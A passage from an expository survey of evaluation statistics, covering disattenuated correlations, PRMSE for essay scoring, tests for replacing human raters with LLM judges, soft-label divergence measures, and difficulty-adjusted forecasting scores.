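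Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found both problems when they correlated two scores of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. They averaged each score over two training runs and computed the correlation separately within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of labeled photographs. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, which inflates the result just as a near-zero spread inflates a scaled error. The two scores also came from the same training runs, so they shared some errors. Using separate runs removes the shared errors, but Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected value is still infinite, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero.

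Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting a corrected correlation above 1.0 as 1.0. This hides the evidence that the reliability estimate was bad. An equally bad estimate that raised a correlation from 0.6 to 0.95 would attract no attention. Li and Ni instead correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In a simulation with 500 items, this gave a mean squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.105 for no correction. With only a few raters and a few dozen items, the method may well make no correction, leaving the evaluator with the raw correlation.

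Schumacker also repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that corrected and uncorrected correlations are not directly comparable. A table that lists one model's corrected score next to another's raw score is misleading even if both numbers are right.

### PRMSE in essay scoring

Testing companies use software to score essays and check it against human raters. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a measure that estimates the software's error against the true score, meaning the average that an essay would receive from endlessly many raters. Its full name is proportional reduction in mean squared error, and the formula is

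PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

A perfect system gets 1, and a system no better than giving every essay the average score gets 0.

We can't observe true scores, but we can estimate the typical size of raters' errors from how much two raters disagree. Suppose two people score every essay and the average squared difference between their scores is 0.40. Half of that, 0.20, is the error variance of one rating, and the mean of the two ratings has an error variance of 0.10. If the software's mean squared error against that mean is 0.25, then 0.10 of it comes from the raters and 0.15 from the software. If the variance of the mean ratings across essays is 0.60, then 0.10 of that is rater error and the other 0.50 is the variance of the true scores. The uncorrected R² is 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 0.58, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

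Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated essays, for which they knew the true scores. They evaluated the same scoring system, which had an R² of 0.80 against those scores, using pairs of raters whose correlation with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The system's R² against the raters' averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

The more common practice of comparing human-human agreement with human-machine agreement did worse. The difference between the two correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.30 for the same system. When different systems were compared with different raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model "exceeds human agreement" on one dataset and another falls short on a different one.

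PRMSE needs a lot of data. Some values were around 1.6 with 100 double-scored essays and raters who agreed poorly. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-scored essays, or perhaps 500 if the raters' correlation is above 0.65. The measure assumes that rater error averages zero and does not depend on the essay, so any bias the software shares with all the raters, such as a preference for long essays, raises the software's PRMSE. On a single set of essays and ratings, PRMSE does not change the ranking of systems.

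### Tests for LLM judges

A researcher who wants to replace a human rater with an LLM judge needs a yes-or-no decision. Three recent tests provide one, unlike a correlation or a PRMSE of 0.7, and all three set the threshold by comparison with human raters.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions. Three trained annotators and each model compared every answer with a reference and marked it wrong, partly right or right. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 did. A judge that is always somewhat too harsh can pass this step, so the second step uses Cohen's kappa, which measures actual agreement. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. The test computes

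z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

Judges with z between −1 and 1 count as "human-like", and there were 23 of them. Another four had z above 1. Han and colleagues call these "super-consistent" and include them in the top tier, while noting that such high agreement could mean either better reliability or oversimplified judgment. (The study recomputes the human average for each judge's group, which is why a judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of only −0.04.)

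The weak point is the divisor, a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, because three annotators form three pairs. It reflects how evenly the pairs agree more than how much they agree. Pairs with kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 have the same average, 0.80, as pairs with 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, but the standard deviation is 0.008 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. A judge with a kappa of 0.70 would fail in the first case, at 12 standard deviations below the human average, and easily pass in the second. One erratic annotator can therefore make the test much easier. The results also depend on the cutoff. Requiring z between −0.5 and 0.5 reduces the human-like group from 23 judges to 12, while widening the range to ±1.5 moves all four "super-consistent" judges into the human-like group.

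Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human directly. The procedure needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Hold out one annotator. On each item, check whether the model or the held-out annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
2. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model.
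3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus a margin ε.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model may replace the humans if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the model does at least as well as the annotator on 70 percent of the items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80 percent. The gap of 0.1 is smaller than the margin for an expert, so with enough items the model would win, but it is not smaller than the margin for a crowd worker, so there the model would not win. Setting the margins this way makes sense as a decision about cost, but it makes the standard loosest where the human labels are presumably best,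 and a pass does not show that the model is as accurate as an expert.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about color but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic would learn more from these separate results than from the overall result.

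Disagreement among the annotators can make this test harder or easier for a model to pass. If the annotators are inconsistent, the comparison becomes noisy and a good model may fail to achieve a statistically significant win. But weak annotators are easier to beat, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose them on purpose. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report inter-annotator agreement with the test result and to use a margin below 0.1 when agreement is low.

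The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item, which is unusual in large datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three labels with the model's. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel, and repeats the process 300 times with new samples. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is reliably no more than a margin below the human panel's. With c as the tolerance, k as the panel size and R as the human agreement, the margin is

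ε = c × (3/k) × (1 − R)

Omar and colleagues calibrated c on panels of three, which is why the formula contains a 3, and they recommend c = 0.1. For panels of that size, the margin is therefore 0.1 × (1 − R). If human agreement (R) is 0.4, the margin is 0.06 and the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.34. If human agreement is 0.8, the margin is 0.02 and the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.78.

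The condition is a form of division by human disagreement, because the model passes if (1 − mixed agreement) is less than 1.1 times (1 − human agreement). Disagreement may therefore grow by up to 10 percent. The model is in only two of the three pairs in each mixed panel, so it could disagree with humans about 15 percent more than they disagree with each other and still pass, ignoring small changes in the correction for chance.

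The scaling makes the margin small on easy tasks. On Flickr8k, where experts rated image captions, human agreement was 0.87 and the margin was 0.013. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.7 Flash's lowered agreement to 0.85, so the model failed. The same loss of 0.02 would be well within the margin on a task where human agreement was 0.4.

When human agreement is very low, a judge that guesses at random can pass the test. Random labels remove the agreement from two of the three pairs, so overall agreement falls to about a third of its value. If human agreement is 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095. In simulations, random judges never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

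They applied it to 18 models acting as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35.3 percent). With each judge's best prompting technique, they passed in 95 (47.3 percent). The higher figure is somewhat generous because up to five attempts on the same data gave a judge more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but all failed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.61.

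Omar and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with both human votes and original labels, to check the test against accuracy rather than agreement. Individual annotators were 94 percent accurate on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but people rarely disagree about these photographs, and the majority is nearly always right. The result may not carry over to tasks where experts often make the same mistakes, because the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

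A model can also pass against the whole pool of raters while disagreeing with a minority of them. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed when the test drew raters from the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four still passed. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Expected accuracy

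An evaluator can also estimate how well a human would do without recruiting another expert. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a new expert would choose the majority label as often as the existing experts did. If three of five radiologists see a disease, a sixth would match the majority with probability 0.6. An expert's expected accuracy on the whole dataset is the average of these probabilities. If the probability is 0.6 on every item, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If it is 0.9, the chance is 99 percent.

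For rare conditions, evaluators often use F1, which combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of positive cases found. If p is the probability of matching the majority and m is the share of positive cases, the expected F1 is

2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

If nine in ten experts agree on every case (p = 0.9), a typical expert would score an F1 of 0.90 when half the cases are positive but only 0.64 when a tenth are.

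Elangovan and colleagues tested these predictions on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Five radiologists' votes supplied the reference labels for 500 X-rays, and three other radiologists served as the human comparison. When the five were unanimous, the other three were 95 percent accurate on average. When the vote was three to two, they were 63 percent accurate, close to the expected 60.

These differences matter for claims that a model has reached human level. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's overall F1 of 0.66 nearly matched the radiologists' 0.68, but it was 0.35 behind on the X-rays where all five reference radiologists agreed. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 22 points lower. On the three-to-two cases, the models still scored about 0.76 but the radiologists fell to 0.72, so the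 models caught up only because the reference labels were noisier. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80 percent. A held-out human baseline can be split the same way, with contested items reported separately.

Small panels also bias expected accuracy upward. Suppose an X-ray is so ambiguous that every radiologist is effectively tossing a coin. In a panel of five, the majority would contain 69 percent of the votes on average, so the formula would predict an accuracy of 0.69. But a sixth radiologist would match the majority only half the time. This bias may partly explain why the radiologists reached 95 percent on the unanimous cases instead of 100.

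### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A model can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, so a model that has reached human agreement may still have room to improve. Researchers often say this is impossible, but that confuses a typical rater's score with the best possible one. Suppose each of two raters is right about a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80 percent of the time, because only one person's mistakes can cause disagreement instead of two people's.

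*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated annotators. Two annotators labeled items at random, with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labeled 100 new items. The model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67 by F1 and 0.35 by kappa, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58 and 0.16. The model did better because it learned the annotators' shared tendency and applied it without their randomness.

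Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. When the annotators had different thresholds for saying yes, the model's advantage grew because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model usually kept its advantage when the annotators were more consistent or when it lacked a second feature that they used. It fell short of human agreement mainly when that feature was important or when its answers were random too. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 settings. We can infer little about real systems from this proportion, since Richie and colleagues chose the settings to include both outcomes. But they also cite a 2017 review in which Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems that exceeded human agreement.

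The simulations convincingly refute the general claim, and Spearman's formula also contradicts it. If two equally reliable raters correlate at 0.49, a single rating has a reliability of 0.49, and a perfect model would correlate with either rater at √0.49, or 0.70. This ceiling holds only if the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, so a model that has learned a particular rater's habits can exceed it. Calderon and colleagues prove that on their test the best possible judge always gives the annotators' majority vote or mean, so a judge that corrected the majority's mistakes would score worse.

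The mistaken belief has influenced which datasets researchers build. Richie and colleagues describe how the SimLex-999 team collected new ratings for their word-similarity benchmark partly because models had reached the level of agreement among human raters on older benchmarks. Those older benchmarks could still have shown which models were better.

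## Scoring against the full distribution of human answers

Scaled errors and human baselines usually depend on one reference answer per item. Another option is to use all the raters' answers as the reference. If 60 of 100 people call a reply sarcastic and 40 do not, the reference is a 60/40 split, called a soft label, and the evaluator measures how far the model's probabilities are from it. The model then has to predict the disagreement too, so the evaluator doesn't need to divide the error by it.

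### Disagreement as part of the answer

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is the most sweeping defense of this approach. Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and is most closely tied to agreement. They would replace the single correct label with "crowd truth", in which many people annotate the same sentence and their answers together show the range of reasonable interpretations.

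Plank (2022) makes a narrower claim in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be correct. The term excludes errors caused by slips of attention. Plank also accepts that there is a single true answer where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird, but does not accept one for whether a comment is toxic.

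Researchers first treated variation in human answers as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that it is also worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the diversity of human values. They suggest measuring "pluralism fidelity", or how closely a model's distribution of answers matches people's. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, also call the idea of a single ground truth a fallacy.

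If researchers keep the variation in human answers only as a useful signal, they can drop it when it doesn't help, but not if preserving it is an end in itself. Even then, some uses require one answer. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, however much people disagree. For such cases, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions.

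### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Let pᵢ be the share of raters who chose answer i, and qᵢ the probability that the model gave it. Two closely related scores are

cross-entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q over all raters, where q is the probability the model gave to a rater's answer. Both scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and lower is better.

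Suppose raters split 60/40 on an item. Model A gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 and model B gives it 0.60. Both pick the majority answer, so they are equally accurate, but they score differently when their probabilities are compared with the raters' 60/40 split.

| | Model A (0.99) | Model B (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the majority answer | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy | 1.85 | 0.67 |
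| KL divergence | 1.18 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.14 | 0 |

Model B matches the raters perfectly and still has a cross-entropy of 0.67. The reason is that cross-entropy has two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the raters' answers and the KL divergence of the model's answers from theirs. The entropy of a 60/40 split is 0.67 nats, so Model A's score of 1.85 includes 0.67 from the raters' disagreement and 1.18 from the model's error. The KL divergence already excludes human disagreement, so dividing it by the raters' spread would correct for disagreement twice.

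The entropy of the human answers is the same for every model, so cross-entropy and KL divergence rank models identically on the same items, but cross-entropy is harder to compare between items. On an item where the raters are unanimous, a model that assigns their answer a probability of only 0.60 has a cross-entropy of 0.51, which looks better than model B's score for perfectly matching the raters on the 60/40 item.

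Dividing the error by the spread of human answers reduces the penalty on contested items, but scoring against soft labels penalizes confident models most on those items. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.99, the penalty, measured as KL divergence, is 0.01 nats when all the raters chose that answer and 1.18 nats when they split 60/40 in its favor.

KL divergence suits a model whose probabilities people will act on, because it heavily penalizes treating a real possibility as negligible. The penalty has no upper limit. If model A gave the majority answer a probability of 0.999, its divergence would be 2.09, and at exactly 1 it would be infinite. Infinite divergence is a practical problem when evaluators estimate the model's distribution by asking it the same question ten times, since an answer that some raters chose may never appear.

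The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats (1 with base-2 logarithms). If model A raised its probability from 0.99 to 1, its score would rise only from 0.14 to 0.16. The measure suits sampled answers but is poor at detecting dangerous overconfidence. Some papers report its square root under the same abbreviation, so readers should check which version a paper uses before comparing numbers.

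Neither divergence accounts for the order of the labels. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize how urgently a patient needs care, has four ordered levels. If every rater chooses the lowest level, a model that always chooses the second level and a model that always chooses the fourth have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines work as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. By this measure, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 3. For ordered labels with equal steps, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions.

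Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results and that the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is more intuitive for yes-or-no labels. An odd case is easy to construct with the 60/40 item. A model that gives the majority answer 0.40 has a KL divergence of 0.08, while one that gives it 0.80 has 0.10. Both are off by 0.20, but the first model scores better even though it favors the minority answer. The Manhattan distance is 0.40 for both.

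### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Two datasets made this kind of scoring practical. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 photographs, or about 51 per photograph. Each participant sorted 200 images into ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. The researchers excluded 14 participants who did badly on obvious images. They wanted low-resolution photographs, only 32 pixels wide, because people rarely disagree about sharp ones.

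Networks with nearly perfect accuracy matched the votes poorly. PyramidNet, for example, had a cross-entropy of 0.12 against the original labels and 0.54 against the human votes. After further training on the votes, these became 0.13 and 0.28. Some of the remaining 0.28 is the entropy of the votes themselves, which no model can remove. That entropy is the same before and after training, so the whole drop from 0.54 reflects a closer match to the votes. Training on votes also raised average accuracy across eight types of network from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on the test set least like the training photographs. This supports treating disagreement as a useful signal, but it doesn't show whether disagreement is valuable in itself.

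ChaosNLI does the same for natural language inference, in which people decide whether a statement definitely follows from a text, definitely contradicts it, or neither. To build it, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from existing benchmarks, including some from a related task about which of two events better explains an outcome. Annotators had to pass a test first, and about a tenth of their later items were hidden checks with known answers.

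Nie and colleagues chose the 3,113 standard inference items from cases on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 annotators, the majority label changed on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI items. For example, three of five annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 said that this did not follow. The larger group was still divided on other items. Exactly half thought that a person gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety".

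Nie and colleagues also collected labels from a second group of 100 people on a sample of items, which gives a human baseline for the divergence. On the MNLI items, the KL divergence between the two groups was 0.04. The best of nine models, DistilBERT, scored 0.67, which was worse than the 0.36 from giving all three labels equal probability. DistilBERT was also the least accurate of the nine. These models are now old, but the result shows why a divergence should be reported with a simple baseline, since a model can score well by spreading probability across the labels on every item.

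*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used both datasets to test ways of adjusting a model's confidence to match how often it is right. When the adjustment treated the majority vote as correct, the models remained overconfident relative to the full set of votes, with an average gap of 10 to 12 percentage points on ChaosNLI. This is expected because majority-vote labels count the majority answer as simply right, even on an item where the vote split 60/40. Adjusting to the soft labels instead removed much of the gap.

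### How well current models match the distribution

In the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, teams compete to predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the third edition, held in 2025. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. The organizers replaced the cross-entropy used in earlier editions with the Manhattan distance for unordered labels and the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale, so scores on the six-point sarcasm scale and the eleven-point paraphrase scale are not comparable.

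On irony, the best system had a Manhattan distance of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that always predicts the most common distribution. This distance counts the error on both "ironic" and "not ironic", so the best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average and the baseline by 26. The gain is small, but the target is also noisy. With five raters, which is typical for this dataset, and a true share of 30 percent, the observed share would differ from the true share by about 17 points on average.

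The three best systems overall predicted how each annotator would label an item and then combined these predictions into a distribution. This worked partly because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition did not test predictions for new annotators, which most evaluators would need.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used soft labels to evaluate models that process video and text. People answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. On two questions, including whether a post was political, Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.667, and the study scored models against the majority vote. On the other three, including whether a post was intolerant, alpha was between 0.38 and 0.55, and the study compared the models' average answers over five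 runs with the share of people who said yes.

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the medium-sized one was clearly better on intolerance, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.31 for the largest. But the largest of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models was the best of its family on four of the six measures. On whether a post was mainly meant to entertain, all six models did worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent. They scored between 0.26 and 0.38, while always answering 50 percent can never give a Brier score above 0.25, because the share of human answers is never more than 0.5 away.

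Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four small language models each label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. Three to five people had labeled each comment, choosing from 28 categories. The models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. RoBERTa, an older type of model trained on the same collection of comments, scored 0.30. The entropy of the language models' answers was also a poor guide to which comments people disagreed about. Its correlation with the entropy of the human answers was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

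Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the language models, but it did not understand the disagreement much better than the others. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its score to caution, since it chose "neutral" far more often than people did and so avoided large errors. It also had the lowest average error on a second dataset, where people rated emotions from 1 to 5, because it kept its ratings near the middle, but other models' ratings correlated better with people's. Reporting only an average divergence could easily reward this kind of hedging, so it helps to report the entropy correlation too.

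The divergence of 0.45 is hard to interpret because the study gives no human baseline. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), GPT-5's labels diverged from the human labels by 0.47, but when the researchers repeatedly split the human labels into two groups, the groups diverged from each other by 0.35.

One likely cause of the mismatch is the training that makes models follow instructions. It teaches a model to give one good answer, which seems to make it worse at representing several. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the distribution of people's answers, compared models before and after this training. The training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on questions where people were divided.

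### When the experts are wrong

The main objection to soft labels is that a model gets a perfect score for reproducing the experts' mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of a panel of doctors call a tumor benign, 40 percent call it malignant, and a biopsy shows that it is malignant. A model that gives "malignant" a probability of 0.99 has a KL divergence of 2.09 from the panel, while a model that gives it 0.40 has a divergence of 0. Measured against the biopsy, the divergences are 0.01 for the first model and 0.92 for the second, so the soft label ranks the two models in the wrong order.

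A vote share is also not the probability that an answer is right. If every doctor is 60 percent sure that a tumor is benign and has to choose one label, they all choose "benign" and the soft label is 100/0. A model that reported the doctors' actual confidence, 0.60, would receive a penalty of 0.51 nats. ChaosNLI instructed uncertain annotators to choose the best category, so its labels also leave out each person's doubt.

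Most defenders of soft labels reply that they don't intend them for such questions. Plank, for example, makes an exception for questions with high agreement. Nie and colleagues recommend their method especially for tasks that describe how people use language rather than test established knowledge. The organizers of the second Learning with Disagreements task restricted it to subjective questions. Leonardelli (2023) explains in *SemEval-2023 task 11* that a single label most obviously misrepresents the data for these questions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model's confidence in a factual claim should match how often such claims are correct, and that its outputs should match a reference distribution only where many answers are valid.

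This reply works, but it leaves the method with no way to score a diagnosis or a forecast that has an outcome. Aroyo and Welty could avoid this limit by denying that there is any truth for the experts to miss. That is hard to believe about a tumor, since a biopsy can show that most of a panel was wrong.

### Which questions have one right answer?

A 60/40 vote can mean that the question has two defensible answers or that 40 percent of the raters made a mistake, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. Plank's criterion of high agreement is therefore not enough, because people also disagree about hard factual questions. The split in Ruiz and colleagues' study has the same weakness. On a medical benchmark, a rule that switches to soft labels whenever alpha is low would fail to penalize models for copying experts' errors on the questions that experts find hardest.

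A better test is whether more evidence about the item would lead competent raters to agree. A sharper version of a CIFAR-10H photograph would show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The votes therefore measure how blurry the image is, and a model should not lose marks for correctly identifying the animal with near certainty. But more evidence might not settle whether a joke is offensive. Evaluators can apply this test before anyone votes, so the experts' disagreement does not influence the choice of scoring rule.

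For some items, it is unclear whether annotators disagree because they interpret the item differently or because some made a mistake. Xu and colleagues discuss a ChaosNLI item that asks whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence that says this of technological advances in general. Of 100 annotators, 82 said that it follows, 1 said that it contradicts the sentence, and 17 said that it does neither. The 17 may have been stricter about what a general statement implies, and the 1 may have misclicked. The answers to one item can therefore include both differences in interpretation and errors, and a soft label counts both.

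Asking raters for reasons can help separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. The inference dataset in the 2025 competition comes from a project in which four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. A label whose explanation nobody accepts is probably a mistake. *EVADE* (2025) tried to automate this by having language models write and rate explanations for the possible labels. Discarding low-rated explanations brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI distribution as the threshold rose to about 0.8, but higher thresholds made the match worse, presumably because they also removed legitimate answers. Xu and colleagues concede that explanations provide context but do not fully solve the problem.

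When an evaluator can't tell which kind of question an item is, it is worth scoring the models against both the soft label and the best available single answer. If the ranking is the same, the classification doesn't affect the choice of model. If the ranking differs, the evaluator should look for an outcome or an independent check on the items that cause the difference.

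## Adjusting for question difficulty in forecasting

A forecast whose outcome is known has to be scored against that outcome, not against soft labels, but scores on different questions are hard to compare. A forecaster who gives 95 percent to a candidate running unopposed gets a Brier score of 0.0025. One who gives 60 percent to the winner of a very close race gets a worse score, 0.16, but may well be the better forecaster. Many forecasting researchers therefore adjust each score for how hard the question proved to be, not for how much people disagreed beforehand.

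Difficulty is different from disagreement. If every forecaster gives an event a probability of 50 percent, nobody disagrees, but everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it happens. If everyone says 90 percent and the event doesn't happen, there is again no disagreement, and everyone has a squared error of 0.81. Whether forecasters tend to disagree more on the questions they get wrong is an empirical question.

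Some adjustment is necessary when forecasters answer different questions, because scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compared seven language models, the question accounted for 85.2 percent of the variance in Brier scores and the model for 0.5 percent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* attributes 62 percent of the variance in its own data to question difficulty. A worse model can therefore rank above a better one if its questions are slightly easier.

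Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, collected forecasts from over 4,300 people on more than 300 questions between 2011 and 2014. Participants could skip any question, and almost two-thirds of the possible person-question pairs have no forecast. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, point out that people tend to pick questions that look easy or fall in their own field, so their average scores overstate their expertise.

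### Standardized scores and peer scores

Researchers on the Good Judgment Project standardized Brier scores within each question by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If a hard question has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a forecaster who scores 0.20 gets −1, which is better than average. On an easy question with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a score of 0.06 becomes +0.5, which is worse than average even though the raw score is much lower.

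Timing also affects difficulty, since a forecast made the day before a deadline is usually easier than one made two months earlier. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested combinations of people and software, therefore standardized scores separately for each day a question was open (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2024). If someone joined late, the organizers filled in the earlier days with the median score of the other forecasters. This stopped people from gaining by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious.

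The forecasting site Metaculus uses subtraction alone. Its peer score compares the probability p that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to it:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln(geometric mean of the others' probabilities))

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and three others give it 50, 60 and 70 percent. If the event happens, the geometric mean of the others' probabilities is 0.594 and the forecaster's peer score is 30. If it doesn't, the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.20, the others' geometric mean is 0.391, and the peer score is −67. When everyone is equally wrong on a question, everyone's peer score is zero. However, the same forecasts score higher against weak forecasters than against strong ones.

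Adjusting for difficulty does not remove luck. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40.

### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often take different versions of a test. A common model gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a right answer is

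1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates more able people from less able ones. On a question with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1, a person with ability θ = 1 has a 73 percent chance of being right and a person with θ = 0 has a 50 percent chance. If a is 3, the chances are 95 and 50 percent.

Bo and colleagues adapted the model to forecasts by replacing right and wrong answers with Brier scores, after rounding each forecast to one of six values. They fitted it to 241 of the most active Good Judgment Project forecasters and 157 yes-or-no questions. The model estimates each person's expertise from their Brier scores, weighted by each question's discrimination. Expertise estimates from the project's first three years predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than their average Brier scores from those three years did. This is good evidence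 that the weights help measure skill, since the fourth-year scores weren't used to fit them.

Weighting questions by discrimination, meaning how well they separate good forecasters from poor ones, has almost the opposite effect of dividing by the spread. If all forecasters give nearly the same probability, they get nearly the same score, so the question has low discrimination. Dividing by the spread would give that question the most weight. A question on which good forecasters say 90 percent and poor ones say 40 is very informative if the event happens, but dividing by the spread would reduce its weight. For ranking forecasters, disagreement can therefore be a reason to count a question more.

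Item response models treat forecasting as a single skill, so they do not fit someone who is excellent at forecasting elections but poor at forecasting commodity prices. They also need many forecasts per question to estimate discrimination reliably.

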